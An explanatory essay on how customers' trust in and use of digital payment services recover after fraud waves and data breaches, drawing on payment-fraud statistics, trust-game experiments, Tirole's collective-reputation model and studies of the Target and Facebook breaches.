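# How digital trust recovers after deception shocks, and what this means for AI

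## Trust, use and fraud in digital payments

Digital payments move money between accounts by phone, card or computer. Someone paying in cash can see who takes it, but someone who types in a phone or account number depends on the company running the service to keep their balance safe, and on the stranger at the other end to be who they claim to be. Fraudsters exploit that dependence. When a wave of fraud reaches a payment service, some customers leave, some stay and take more care, and some carry on as before. Economists, regulators and payment companies study whether customers return, what brings them back, and whether the service is any safer when they do. Online marketplaces and telephone calls raise the same questions because people there also deal with others they cannot see.

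Fraud affects a small share of payments. Payment firms in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) reported €4.2 billion of fraudulent payments in 2024, according to the European Banking Authority and European Central Bank's *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* (2025). That was 17% more than the year before, but still only about 0.002% of the value of all payments. In Ireland, roughly one payment in 10,000 is fraudulent, according to the Central Bank of Ireland's *Payment fraud increases by 27% to reach €179 million in 2025* (2026). At that rate, if fraud fell evenly on all payments, about one in 28 people who make one payment a day would experience fraud within a year.

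Surveys give much higher figures. Houtti, Roy and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Scam Exposure, Victimization, Types, Vectors, and Reporting*, questioned 8,369 people in 12 countries and found that on average 15% of a country's internet users had lost money to a scam in the past year. Respondents could count anything they regarded as a scam, including scams paid in cash or gift cards. On average, half of the people scammers targeted never reported it to anyone.

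### Trust and use

Trust is a person's belief that a service, or the people they meet through it, will not cheat them. Use is what people do, such as making payments, answering calls and keeping accounts open.

People can easily keep using a payment app they don't trust. A hairdresser might think the app on her phone is full of crooks because a cousin lost a month's wages through it, yet still pay with it every day because the café next door, the bus and her shampoo wholesaler expect it. Her payment record would look the same as a satisfied customer's. She may also have partly withdrawn, by keeping little money in the app, paying only people she knows and handing over her rent in cash. She would then make about as many payments as before but put much less money at risk, a change that a company would miss if it only counted active customers.

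She might also distrust either the company or the strangers who use its app. She could believe that the company keeps her balance perfectly safe and still assume that every stranger who contacts her through the app is a thief.

### Three ways to pay

A mobile money account is an account with a phone company that the customer uses from a phone. The customer gives cash to an agent, usually a small shopkeeper, and receives the same value in electronic money. She can then send it to anyone in the country by phone number, and the recipient can exchange it for cash at another agent. *Mobile Money* (Suri, Aker and colleagues, 2023) describes the agent as a trader who buys electronic money and sells it like any other goods. The customers' cash ends up in accounts at commercial banks. According to the *Mobile Money Glossary* (2024) from the GSMA, the mobile operators' trade body, the holder of those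 accounts typically keeps the money in trust for users in common-law countries, while users elsewhere usually have a claim to it under contract law.

Mobile money transfers are difficult to reverse. In Kenya, customers of M-PESA, the country's dominant mobile money service, can ask its operator, Safaricom, for a reversal. Safaricom then contacts the recipient and promises an update within two hours (Safaricom, *M-PESA Reversal*). The recipient can decline, which leaves the sender to approach the recipient directly or go to the police (People Daily, *Safaricom explains steps to take when wrong-money recipient declines MPESA reversal requests*, 2026). Safaricom cannot recover the money once the recipient has withdrawn it as cash (People Daily, *M-Pesa transactions that are ineligible for reversal by Safaricom*). Safaricom designed these procedures for mistyped numbers, but their limits also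 help thieves. If a thief withdraws the money before the victim contacts customer service, the victim normally bears the loss.

In an instant bank transfer, such as one made through Britain's Faster Payments System, the payer instructs her bank to send money to an account number, and the receiving bank credits it almost at once. Her bank cannot pull the money back by itself. It can only ask the receiving bank to freeze whatever is left, which may be nothing, because fraudsters collect the money in a mule account (one that exists to receive and pass on stolen funds) and often move it straight into a second. Houtti and colleagues class real-time payments among the irreversible methods that scammers favour. Customers across the European Economic Area bore about 85% of fraud losses on bank transfers of all speeds in 2024, according to the EBA and ECB. Britain, by contrast, has required banks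 to refund most victims of transfer scams since October 2024.

In a card payment, by contrast, the shop requests the money. Its terminal or website sends the card details and the amount through the shop's bank and the card network to the bank that issued the card, which approves or refuses the payment within seconds. The money usually follows a day or more later. Both banks have agreed to the network's dispute rules, so the card issuer can claim the money back from the shop's bank weeks after the sale, which is called a chargeback. Customers are therefore much better protected than with a transfer, though how much better depends on where they live. Cardholders bore 38% of card fraud losses across the area in 2024, but often more than 70% in countries such as Slovakia and Hungary, while in Ireland the payment firms covered over 80%.

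### Authorised and unauthorised fraud

In unauthorised fraud, a thief takes money without the account holder making or approving the payment. In authorised fraud, which British sources call authorised push payment (APP) fraud, a thief tricks the account holder into making the payment.

Card fraud and bank transfer fraud usually work differently. In 2024 the thief issued the payment order in about nine-tenths of European card fraud by value, typically with stolen card details. In bank transfer fraud, 74% of the value came from manipulating the payer, up from 65% a year earlier. Bank transfers are also the hardest kind of payment to reverse.

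In Britain, victims of authorised fraud lose far more per case than victims of unauthorised fraud and are less likely to be refunded. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), which the banks' trade body compiles from its members' records, puts the total stolen in 2025 at £1.28 billion. Of this, £703.4 million was unauthorised, spread over 3.8 million cases, or about £184 a case. Banks refund almost all card cases, which make up 99% of the unauthorised total. Authorised fraud came to £576.4 million over 248,070 cases, or about £2,300 each. Victims got back £354.3 million of it, a little over 60%, though an individual victim may recover nothing.

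In American law, whether a deceived customer is protected can depend on who starts the transfer. Under the rules set out in the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs*, a transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the customer starts it, without real authority and without benefit to the customer. If a caller pretending to be from the bank persuades a customer to read out the code on her phone, then uses it to empty her account, the transfer is unauthorised. The bank must investigate promptly and correct the error within one business day of establishing it, and it cannot use her carelessness to increase her share of the loss. If the same lie persuades her to enter the transfer herself, it falls outside the definition because she started it, even though her mistake was much the same.

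Someone whose card details leaked from a shop's database can blame the thief, the shop or the bank, but someone who was tricked into making the payment herself also has to question her own judgement and whether she can trust anyone who sounds plausible on the phone. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), commissioned by Britain's payments regulator, lists shame, loss of confidence and reduced trust in other people among the harms of authorised fraud, in addition to the financial loss.

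### Deception shocks and what recovery means

A deception shock is a sudden rise in fraud, or in news or rumours of it, that gives many users reason to doubt a service at once. An example is thousands of customers reporting the same kind of fraud in the same month.

Some people who doubt a payment service have lost money themselves, but usually many more have only heard about losses from a neighbour, a newspaper or the bank's own warnings. Others believe a false story, such as a rumour that a mobile money company has spent its customers' cash when the cash is still in the bank. Victims know their own case in detail but may have little idea how common such cases are, while newspaper readers hear about the worst cases and not the payments that went through normally. Tighter security does not answer a false rumour, because there is no fraud to reduce, so the company has to find a way to show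 that the money is there. In practice these sources of doubt mix, because a real fraud can easily lead to exaggerated stories.

"Recovery" is also ambiguous. It can mean that use returns to its old level, that trust does, or that fraud falls, and none of these guarantees the others. The hairdresser lost her trust but used the service as much as before, so a payments chart would show no drop to recover from. Customers may also return in full because the alternatives are worse, while fraud continues at the same rate. Total fraud can fall without the service becoming any safer if frightened customers stop paying strangers, because thieves then have fewer people to cheat. It therefore helps to look at fraud as a share of payments as well as in total. Someone who has closed her account will find it hard to notice a real improvement, because she no longer makes the payments that would have gone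 well.

### How researchers measure it

Use is the easiest of the three to measure, because payment companies record every transaction. Fraud is harder, because the figures depend on how scams are dated and which payments are counted. Frontier Economics dated British scams by the day they happened and found their value falling after October 2024. UK Finance dates them by when the bank closed the claim, and shows authorised fraud losses rising by 19% in 2025. Part of the gap comes from investment scams, which victims can take years to recognise. UK Finance also covers more kinds of payment, including transfers abroad.

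To find out what a shock did to use, researchers commonly compare affected users with unaffected ones, before and after. Economists call this difference-in-differences. Suppose fraud hits mobile money in one district, and the average user there goes from ten payments a month to six. In a neighbouring district with no fraud, the average goes from ten to nine over the same months, perhaps because the harvest season has ended. The estimated effect of the fraud is the change in the first district minus the change in the second:

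(6 − 10) − (9 − 10) = −3 payments a month.

The subtraction is valid only if both districts would have changed by the same amount without the fraud, which nobody can observe. If people in the second district heard about the fraud and cut back a little, the fraud caused part of their drop too, and the estimate of three is too small. The method doesn't work without an unaffected group. Britain's refund rule applied to every payment firm at the same time, so Frontier Economics could not statistically separate its effect from other changes, and had to base its judgement on industry data, interviews and surveys of firms.

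In a randomised trial, researchers use chance to decide who receives, say, a warning, a refund promise or information about which agents are honest. The groups then differ on average only in what they received, so researchers can estimate the effect of the intervention without guessing what would have happened anyway. The main weakness is realism. Researchers cannot ethically cause people to lose their savings, so trials tend to test repairs or stage small deceptions with small stakes, and a person's reaction to losing a few coins in an experiment may be a poor guide to their reaction to losing their rent money. Trials are also often local and short, whereas a shock can be national and its effects can last for years.

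Surveys are the most direct way to learn about trust because they ask people what they believe. The *APP Fraud Survey 2025* (2025), from Britain's Payment Systems Regulator, covers both how people see the risk of fraud and what happened to its victims. Survey answers can be wrong because people misremember, feel ashamed, or say they have stopped doing things they still do. Houtti and colleagues cite earlier research in which interviewers approached known fraud victims and only about half admitted having been defrauded. Surveys can also miss people. Houtti and colleagues recruited through websites, apps, social networks and email lists and surveyed people online, so their sample was unlikely to include anyone whom fraud had driven off the internet.

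## How people revise their trust after being deceived

In the simplest model of trust, a customer keeps count of the payments that went well and the payments that went badly, treats the share that went well as the chance that the next one will, and keeps paying as long as that chance is high enough. Real people's trust is more complicated, but the model is a useful start because it shows how a single fraud can end years of ordinary use, why the customer may never come back, and what a refund changes.

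### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. A customer has made 100 payments through an app, and two of them went to fraudsters. She therefore expects 98% of her future payments to be good. A good payment is worth 1 to her, and a fraud costs her 40. If p is the chance that a payment is good, the average payment is worth

p × 1 − (1 − p) × 40 = 41p − 40.

That is positive only if p exceeds 40/41, or 97.6%. At 98% the average payment is worth 0.18 to her, so she uses the app.

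Then she loses money to a third fraud. Her estimate falls to 98/101, or 97.0%, which makes the average payment worth −0.22, so she stops using the app. A drop of one percentage point in her estimate has cut her payments from 100 to none.

She needs more than 40 good payments for every fraud. After three frauds she needs more than 120, and she has 98, so 23 more good payments in a row would have brought her estimate back above her threshold. At one payment a day, that would have taken about three weeks. But she has stopped making payments, so she sees no new good ones, and her estimate stays at 97.0% even if the company fixes the problem the next morning.

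Now suppose the company refunds half of every fraud, so that each one costs her 20. The line drops to 20/21, or 95.2%, and she needs only 20 good payments per fraud. The third fraud still lowers her estimate to 97.0%, but she carries on, and it would take two more frauds straight afterwards to drive her out. The refund has done nothing to make the app safer, or to make her think it safer. It helps because she is still there to see the next 23 payments go through. (Whether real refunds keep customers in this way is a question for the evidence on refunds.)

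Customers with a long record are also less likely to leave after a fraud. Someone with 980 good payments and 20 frauds has the same 98% estimate, but one more fraud lowers it only to 97.9%, so she stays. For someone who joined last week and had ten good payments before the first fraud, the estimate drops to 91%. The model therefore predicts that a wave of fraud will mostly drive out newer customers, who have few good payments to offset it.

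### The learning trap

A customer who has stopped using a service, and so never finds out that it has become safe, is in a learning trap. Organisational researchers call a general form of this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and would never sit on one again, hot or cold. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, used the effect to explain how learning could make people and organisations avoid risks and resist change, behaviour usually attributed to temperament. They argued that anyone who repeats what worked and drops what failed will end up biased against things that happened to go badly early on.

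The bias comes from which mistakes get corrected. A customer who thinks too well of an app keeps paying, gets cheated, and finds out, while one who thinks too badly of it leaves and learns nothing more about it. Over time the optimistic mistakes disappear and the pessimistic ones accumulate, even if everyone keeps an accurate count of their own good and bad experiences.

*Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2020) extended the theory to learners who choose an option less often, but don't abandon it, when they think it is worse, and showed that the negative bias remains. This matters because partial withdrawal is probably more common than closing an account. The customer in the example would need about three weeks to see 23 good payments if she paid daily, but more than five months if she cut back to one payment a week.

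*Why So Cynical?* (Fetchenhauer and Dunning, 2010) provides direct experimental evidence that one-sided feedback keeps people distrustful. Participants watched short videos of strangers and were asked whether they would trust each one in a game with real money. The details here come from the psychologist Jeremy Dean's summary, *The Trust Gap*. Each of the 120 participants had €7.50, which they could keep or hand to the stranger. Handing it over could raise the pot to €30, which the stranger could then choose to share equally. Trusting therefore paid on average if more than half of the strangers would share. Participants guessed that 52% would, but 80% did.

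Some participants learned what a stranger had chosen only when they had trusted that stranger with money, as happens in ordinary life. Others learned it every time. The second group raised their estimate of the strangers' trustworthiness to 71% and trusted them about 70% of the time. People who got feedback only after trusting, or got none, stayed more cynical. Paying participants for accurate guesses made no difference, so they don't seem to have been exaggerating their suspicion.

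Participants in this study had the same problem as a customer who has left a payment app and can't see how the payments she didn't make would have turned out. But they started out too cynical about strangers who were mostly decent, whereas a customer who leaves after a wave of fraud may be completely right. If 3% of her payments would go to thieves, she should stay away, and doing so becomes a trap only once the service has improved.

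Excess caution might also be sensible. *If only we knew how trustworthy we are*, by Fetchenhauer and colleagues, mentions the argument that people underestimate others' trustworthiness to avoid serious mistakes. Mistaken trust is also the worse error in the worked example, where a fraud costs 40 times what a good payment brings. Someone who avoids a safe app loses a small convenience every day, but someone who stays with a dangerous one can lose a month's rent.

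### What the counting model leaves out

The customer in the example considers only the next payment. If she thought further ahead, she might see a reason to try again, because she could learn from more payments whether the app is safe. Suppose she continues until she is cheated again or has made 23 good payments. By her own estimates, this costs her on average about the value of two good payments, and has a slightly better than even chance of raising her trust back to the level at which she would use the app. That is a poor deal if she expects to make only 20 more payments, but probably a good one if she expects to make thousands. Heavy users should therefore be more willing to try a service again after being cheated.

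She could also experiment by sending small amounts. A payment a tenth of the size risks a tenth of the loss, and it would teach her just as much if thieves were equally interested in small payments. They probably aren't, so a run of safe small payments is probably weak evidence of what would happen to a large one.

The model also gives a payment from three years ago the same weight as one from yesterday. That is a mistake after a deception shock, because the fraud rate has changed and older payments no longer reflect the current risk. If a customer counted only her last 30 payments, a single fraud would lower her estimate of the service's reliability to 96.7%, and she would leave however good her earlier record was. If she kept paying anyway, the fraud would drop out of her count after 30 more payments, whereas the customer who counts every payment would always include all three frauds.

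The feeling of being cheated can also make people less willing to trust. Fetchenhauer and Dunning (2011) discuss an experiment in which people wanted a 54% chance of a good outcome before relying on another person, but only a 37% chance before taking an equivalent lottery. Later work has only partly reproduced the gap, so the size of this "betrayal aversion" is uncertain. Even a modest amount would matter in the worked example. If being cheated hurts as much as losing another 10, each fraud counts as a loss of 50, the line rises to 98.04%, and the customer would have left before the third fraud.

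Feelings may change what people believe as well as how much they mind being deceived. In an experiment reported by Schwerter, people who had good experiences with others became substantially more willing to trust than people who had bad ones, but the difference disappeared when the researchers removed the social element from the experience. Rational learning could not explain the result, nor could mood or changes in income.

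Finally, the customer in the example has so far counted only her own payments. Suppose that, still at 98 good payments and two frauds, she hears that a neighbour has been robbed and adds that fraud to her count. Her estimate falls to 97.0% and she leaves, as if she had been the victim. But the neighbour also made 100 payments that went through normally, and counting those too would have raised her estimate to 98.5%. Hearing about other people's frauds but not their good payments can therefore drive customers away from a service that is still worth using. Le Mens, Kovacs and colleagues (2023) describe a "collective hot stove effect", in which a group's shared valuation of an option goes wrong, as well as an individual's. This could happen to an app's reputation, because once the reviews turn bad, few new customers arrive to write better ones.

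### Lies and bad behaviour in a repeated game

In the counting model, every fraud counts the same, so two people who have seen the same payments should trust equally. *Promises and lies* (Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow, 2006) tested something close to this prediction by giving everyone the same experience and varying only what the other side said about it.

Participants played a version of the trust game, a standard experiment in economics. In each round a participant had $6 and could keep it or pass it to a partner. (She could also take $3 and leave $3 for the partner, but participants rarely did.) If she passed the money, it tripled to $18, and the partner decided how much of it, if any, to give back. An even split left each player with $9, so passing was better than keeping if she expected the partner to split evenly.

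The researchers invented the partner and scripted it to return nothing in rounds 1 and 2 and $9 in each of rounds 3 to 7. All 262 participants, nearly all of them aged 19 to 22, saw this same sequence, even in rounds where they kept their money, because the researchers told them afterwards what the partner would have returned. Participants knew there would be at least seven rounds and were told when the last one was about to start. At the end the researchers drew one round at random and paid each participant her earnings from it.

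Participants were given different sets of handwritten notes. Half received lies before the first two rounds. The partner's first note offered to return $12, and the second, sent after the partner had kept everything, insisted that this time the $12 would "really" come. The other half received no message in those rounds. Before round 3, some participants in each half received a promise ("I will always return $9 every round, including the last one"), some an apology that admitted fault and expressed regret, some both, and some neither. This made eight groups of 30 to 39 people each.

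The lies worked at first but later backfired. Judging by what the partner earned, about 67% of people who received a lie passed their money in the first two rounds, against about 47% of those who got no message. Among participants who got no promise or apology, about 58% passed their money in rounds 3 to 6 if the partner had not lied to them, against 37% if the partner had.

The table shows each message's estimated effect, in percentage points, on the share of participants who passed their money. The estimates come from curves that Schweitzer and colleagues fitted to the decisions. The two rows on messages after lies combine their separate estimates.

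| | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Round 6 | Long run (projected) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lies, with no later message | 0 | −15 | −30 | −36 | −37 |
| Promise, no earlier lies | +58 | +35 | +15 | +7 | 0 |
| Promise after lies | +7 | +12 | +11 | +10 | +8 |
| Apology, no earlier lies | +6 | +7 | +4 | +2 | +2 |
| Apology after lies | −1 | +2 | +5 | +5 | +6 |

In round 3, after everyone had seen the partner keep the money twice, the lies had not yet made a difference. A gap opened once the partner began repeatedly returning $9, even though everyone saw the same behaviour. About 89% of people who had only been treated badly were projected to pass money in the long run, compared with about 52% of those who had also been lied to. A promise and an apology together raised the latter figure to about 73%, which was still lower than in any group that had heard no lies.

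When the partner had not lied earlier, a promise led most people to trust again immediately, before the partner had done anything to deserve it. But by round 6 the groups without a promise had nearly caught up, so the promise only made recovery faster. After lies, a promise did very little to speed up recovery or increase it. The apology had almost no effect in any group. Schweitzer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including that it offered no explanation or restitution. A payment company that returns the money would be offering restitution.

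Schweitzer and colleagues argue that the lies mattered so much, even though the money returned was identical, because they revealed the partner's intention and ruined his credibility. A partner who keeps $18 without having said anything might be greedy, careless or trying his luck, but one who twice promises $12 and both times keeps everything has shown that he meant to do it. The loss of credibility would explain why his later promise had little effect.

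The lies persuaded more people to pass their money, so more people in the deceived groups lost it, whereas many in the other groups only learned what would have happened if they had passed. The lasting damage to trust may therefore come partly from the extra losses, and the experiment can't separate their effect from that of the lies. Schweitzer and colleagues found that people who passed early also tended to pass later, but that may just mean some people are more trusting than others.

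"Never fully recovers" is also a strong conclusion to draw from seven rounds. The long-run gap, estimated by extending a fitted curve, is 37 points with a standard error of 17. The gap in round 6, which participants actually played, is better established, at 36 points with a standard error of 7. In the final survey, participants who got the promise alone also trusted the partner less if he had lied to them, rating him 2.65 rather than 4.77 on a scale where 7 was the most trusting.

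One result supports the worked example. After each decision, participants rated how much they trusted their partner, and 238 of the 262 behaved as if they had a fixed cut-off, passing when their rating was above it and keeping the money when it was below. Trust and use therefore moved together, at least in the game. Outside the laboratory they can diverge, as with the hairdresser who distrusted her app but paid with it every day.

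The design also makes recovery easier than in real life, as Schweitzer and colleagues acknowledge. Participants saw the partner's good behaviour even when they had refused to pass, so nobody could fall into the learning trap. A customer who has left a payment app gets no such information. If lies still caused a 36-point loss among people who had watched three rounds of good behaviour, the damage is probably worse among people who see none of it.

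### Incompetence and dishonesty

Kim, Ferrin and colleagues (2004), in *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion*, asked whether it matters what kind of failure people think they have seen. They had 200 business students act as managers hiring a senior tax accountant and watch a filmed interview. In the film, the recruiter tells the candidate that her former employer said she had once filed a tax return that understated a client's income. Half of the students heard that she hadn't known the tax rules, and the other half heard that she had done it on purpose. The candidate then either apologised and said it would never happen again, or denied the accusation and blamed office politics.

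When a job candidate was accused of ignorance, people were more willing to hire her if she apologised than if she denied it (4.56 against 4.22 on a seven-point scale). When she was accused of cheating, they were more willing to hire her if she denied it (4.45 against 3.57). Oddly, apologising for ignorance barely affected how competent she seemed, but it made her seem more honest.

Kim and colleagues attribute this to how people interpret evidence. Good accountants sometimes make mistakes, so one error is weak evidence of incompetence, and an apology that promises improvement is believable. But people assume that an honest person doesn't cheat even when it would be easy, so one proven act of cheating seems enough to show that someone is dishonest, and an apology confirms that the cheating happened. In the counting model, a mistake is added to the tally like any other bad payment, while a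 deliberate deception can make the customer discard the tally. That would fit the results of the trust game, where the lies caused the lasting damage.

Neither answer fully repaired the damage. In a pilot study with 71 other students, willingness to hire was 4.84 before the accusation of cheating and 2.00 just after it. In the main study, it was 4.45 after the denial, which is most of the way back to 4.84, though the two studies used different students. Answers to the accusation of ignorance also recovered much of the loss, but not all of it.

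Denial can still hurt the guilty if the truth comes out. In a second study, 444 students learned from a memo after the interview whether the state accountancy board had found the candidate guilty or innocent. If she had denied the charge and was found guilty, their willingness to hire her fell to about 2.8, compared with 4.1 or 4.2 if she had apologised. Yet they rated the guilty candidate about as honest when she had denied the charge (2.72) as when she had confessed (2.63).

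### From the laboratory to a payment company

In these experiments, someone does wrong and then tries to make up for it, for example by returning $9 for five rounds. In most payment fraud, the thief disappears and the customer is left dealing with a company that didn't deceive her. She has to revise her trust in both the company and the strangers she might pay through it, but the company can reassure her only about itself.

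The company's own failing will usually look like incompetence, such as letting a thief open a mule account or freezing the money an hour too late. The results of Kim and colleagues suggest that the right response is an apology and a credible claim to have fixed the problem, which customers should be fairly willing to accept. If the company hides a breach, or tells a victim that she must have given away her PIN when it knows otherwise, customers will see the same loss as a matter of honesty, and their trust will be much harder to repair.

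When a caller pretends to be from a bank and tells a customer to move her savings to a "safe account", she may find the bank's next genuine message hard to believe, even if she knows the bank had nothing to do with the call. If so, she would respond to the bank's reassurances as participants in the trust game responded to the promise that followed the lies, although none of these experiments tested that case.

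Research on organisations supports some of this. Rhodes, Clarke and Yamaguchi, drawing on earlier studies, write that an organisation's moral failures reduce trust in it more than performance failures do, and that apologies are less effective at repairing the damage. They add that people find an apology more sincere if it mentions a change of procedure. Fuoli and colleagues note that specialists in crisis communication have generally regarded apology as a company's best strategy, while experiments on trust between individuals have repeatedly found exceptions. Companies also have options that a job candidate doesn't, such as dismissing staff or adopting new rules, which Kim and colleagues left for later research.

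The stakes in the laboratory were also tiny, so the percentages can't be assumed to apply to people who have lost their savings. It still seems likely that, with larger sums, lies would do more lasting damage to trust than losses, and promises would do little to repair it after a lie.

### When a whole group loses its reputation

In a marketplace, or among the shopkeepers who act as mobile money agents, a customer often deals with someone new and knows little about them except the group they belong to, such as sellers on a particular site or agents in a particular town. In *A Theory of Collective Reputations* (working paper 1993, journal article 1996), Tirole showed how one bad episode can then lead to distrust of group members who had no part in it.

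His model has three types of people. Some are always honest, some always cheat, and the rest are opportunists who behave well if a good name is worth more to them than the gains from cheating. Each person meets a new trading partner every period. The partner may or may not discover that the person has cheated before, and doesn't know how long the person has been around. So the partner has to judge each person partly by the group.

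Invented numbers can illustrate the mechanism more simply than Tirole's algebra. A marketplace has 100 sellers, of whom 50 always deliver, 10 always cheat and 40 are opportunists. Buyers identify half of the sellers who have ever cheated. They will place large orders with a clean-looking seller if at least 80% of clean-looking sellers deliver. In normal times the opportunists deliver because large orders are worth having. The 95 clean-looking sellers are then the 50 honest ones, the 40 opportunists and the five cheats that buyers have missed. Of these, 90 deliver, or about 95%, so buyers place large orders.

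Then for one week cheating becomes unusually easy, and all 40 opportunists cheat. With their records spoiled, they have less to lose, so they keep cheating after the week ends. Buyers identify 20 of them. The sellers who still look honest are now the 50 honest ones, 20 opportunists and five old cheats, and only two-thirds of them will deliver. Buyers stop placing large orders with anyone, including the 50 honest sellers.

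Distrust can persist after most of the sellers who cheated in the bad week have left, so newcomers suffer from what Tirole calls the "original sin of their elders". Suppose that 10% of sellers leave each year and that the newcomers are the same mix of types. Even if every new opportunist behaved perfectly, it would take six years for the share of clean-looking sellers who deliver to climb back above 80%. Until then, new opportunists get no large orders however well they behave, so if the wait is long enough they will cheat. The next year's newcomers face the same choice, so the share stays at two-thirds and the marketplace never recovers.

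The lapsed customer would return if she learned that the service had become safe. The buyers here already have the correct figure, two-thirds, so more accurate news about the average seller would not change their minds.

Tirole also used the model to show why short crackdowns fail. If the authorities make cheating unprofitable for one period, it falls for that period and then returns, because one clean period doesn't reduce buyers' suspicion enough to make honesty profitable. The crackdown has to last until buyers would trust a clean record again. He presented this as an example, not a general result, and the details depend on his assumptions. An important one is that buyers can't tell new sellers from established ones. A marketplace that displayed each seller's joining date could keep new sellers from being judged by the record of older ones, as long as cheats couldn't close their accounts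 and open new ones.

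## How far use falls after a fraud or breach, and for how long

In the counting model, one more fraud can end years of ordinary use, and in Tirole's marketplace buyers may stay away for good. Studies of real customers after incidents have mostly found milder effects, typically a small dip in use that lasted between a day and three months. But most of these studies covered leaked data or alarming news, and few of the customers had lost money. A smaller number of studies, which followed people who lost money or bought from a bad seller, suggest that the damage lasts longer and hardly shows in a company's totals.

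### After a data breach

In *Transient Customer Response to Data Breaches of Their Information*, Agarwal, Ghosh and colleagues (2024) examined a breach at a leading food delivery platform in India that exposed users' names, email addresses and passwords, but no payment details. Digital payments fell by about 9% relative to cash payments right after the breach, and the gap closed within three months.

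The 9% probably overstates the fall in digital payments. It comes from a difference-in-differences comparison with cash payments, but the breach changed those too, because some customers kept ordering and paid in cash. If a platform had 100 digital and 100 cash orders a day and five customers switched to cash, digital payments would fall by 5%, but they would be down 9.5% relative to cash. Agarwal, describing the research for general readers, wrote that total use of the app also fell, but that users "had not forsaken the app". Switching to cash is a very easy way to withdraw partially, since the customer gets the same meal either way.

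Few customers left. The rates of joining and quitting changed only slightly and briefly, and customers who paid mostly by digital means were less likely to quit than others, even though they switched to cash for a while. Breaches at a national bank and an online grocer had even weaker effects. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that convenience outweighs customers' worries about payment security. Customers may also not have been very worried, because a leaked email address does little to put a payment at risk, and the data can't distinguish between these explanations.

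Even very sensitive leaks don't always drive people away. After the breach of Ashley Madison, a dating site for people seeking affairs, users deleted more photos but cut their searches and messages only slightly, according to a review of earlier research in *Reactions by Actual Data Breach Victims over Time*, by Rajiv Sabherwal of the University of Arkansas and his co-authors.

Shoppers reacted more strongly. Janakiraman, Lim and Rishika (2018) compared customers of a multichannel retailer whose information had leaked with customers whose information had not. Those whose information had leaked cut their spending after the announcement, by 32% according to Sabherwal and his co-authors, who classify this reaction as short-lived too. The drop may have been larger because shoppers can easily buy the same things elsewhere, whereas people who leave a dating site or a bank have more to rebuild.

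Revenue also recovered after a breach exposed more than 380 million customer records at a hospitality company. The decline lasted about two months, according to a Stevens Institute of Technology summary of research by Dominik Molitor of Fordham University. Revenue includes spending by new customers, though, so it can recover even if some of the guests who left never book again.

### A day of bad news

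News of fraud reaches many more people than the fraud itself. In *Do Newspaper Articles on Card Fraud Affect Debit Card Usage?*, Kosse (2011) measured how this news affected debit card use in the Netherlands, where criminals were skimming cards by copying their magnetic stripes and capturing the PINs. Losses from skimming rose from under €4 million in 2005 to €36 million in 2009. Kosse, an economist at the Dutch central bank, collected 1,586 articles that mentioned skimming, from 54 newspapers, and matched them by day to the number of debit card payments in Dutch shops from 2005 to 2008.

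Card payments vary a lot from day to day for reasons that have nothing to do with fraud, so she estimated an equation of this form:

log(card payments) = calendar and holidays + rain + trend + news of fraud in shops + news of fraud at cash machines.

After accounting for the season, the weather and the general growth of card use, payments were 1.2% lower on days when newspapers mentioned skimming at shop terminals or ticket machines. They were back to normal by the next day. In the same model, about 6 mm of rain lowered payments as much as a day of skimming news, and payments were about 20% higher on the day before the national holiday.

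News of skimming at cash machines seemed to increase card payments in shops instead. They were 1.1% higher the day after, presumably because some people avoided cash machines, ran short of cash and paid by card. Fear of fraud may therefore increase use of the same cards that fraudsters are copying. The evidence for this is weaker, since the rise was only marginally significant in one version of Kosse's model and not significant in the other.

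These results show that a single day's news hardly mattered, but they're less informative about a slow loss of trust. Skimming stories appeared more than once a day on average. If they had gradually made the Dutch warier over the four years, Kosse's equation would have attributed most of the change to the trend. Card use grew throughout, so the trend could hide slower growth at most. A later version of Kosse's paper reports that the effects neither last nor accumulate, but warns against underestimating what media attention costs the payment system as a whole.

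Dutch cardholders had good reasons to keep using their cards. Their banks repaid victims who had taken reasonable care, and the risk later fell. Debit card fraud losses dropped from about €39 million in 2012 to €7 million in 2017, while card turnover rose from about €84 billion to €100 billion, according to the Dutch Payments Association. Losses per €100 of turnover therefore fell from almost 5 cents to less than 1 cent.

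### Lower trust, same use

On 19 December 2013 the American retailer Target announced that hackers might have obtained data from 40 million payment cards used in its shops. The Federal Reserve Bank of Boston happened to be running a survey about the security of different ways to pay. *Did the Target Data Breach Change Consumer Assessments of Payment Card Security?* (Greene and Stavins, 2016) compares the 1,808 people who answered before the news with the 100 who answered after it.

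Of the people who answered before the news, 37% thought debit cards kept personal information secure or very secure, compared with 23% of those who answered afterwards. Greene and Stavins then adjusted for age, income and other differences, and compared each person's rating of debit cards with their ratings of other ways to pay. On that measure, debit cards scored 11.3% lower after the news. Ratings of how well debit cards protected people's money did not detectably change, so respondents seem to have worried more about their personal information than their money.

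The late group also rated credit cards lower. But the same people had already rated them lower in an earlier round that autumn, before anyone knew of the breach, so the news probably wasn't the reason. The two groups' initial ratings of debit cards were about the same.

Debit cards made up 31.1% of people's monthly payments in autumn 2013 and 30.8% a year later, a difference well within the survey's margin of error. But the cards' reputation had not recovered. People who answered in both years rated the overall security of debit cards 3.14 out of 5 before the breach and 3.02 ten months after it, although other events in 2014 may have contributed. Earlier research by Stavins suggested that ratings have very little influence on use. By that estimate, an 11.3% lower rating would move only about one payment in 4,500 away from debit cards.

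Greene and Stavins had only 100 people in the late group, and the survey had no question about whether they had shopped at Target or even heard of the breach. The payments survey was also annual, so it would have missed people avoiding their cards for a few weeks after Christmas.

The best evidence on how trust itself changes over time comes from Facebook. In March 2018 newspapers reported that a political consulting firm, Cambridge Analytica, had helped build a personality quiz app that harvested data on 87 million Facebook users. Only 270,000 people had logged into the app, which also collected data from their friends' profiles. Facebook then created a page where users could check whether the app had taken their data, and in April it began sending out notifications. Sabherwal and his co-authors surveyed American users just before the notifications began and again about two weeks later.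 Of the 380 people who completed both surveys, 104 had learned that they were victims.

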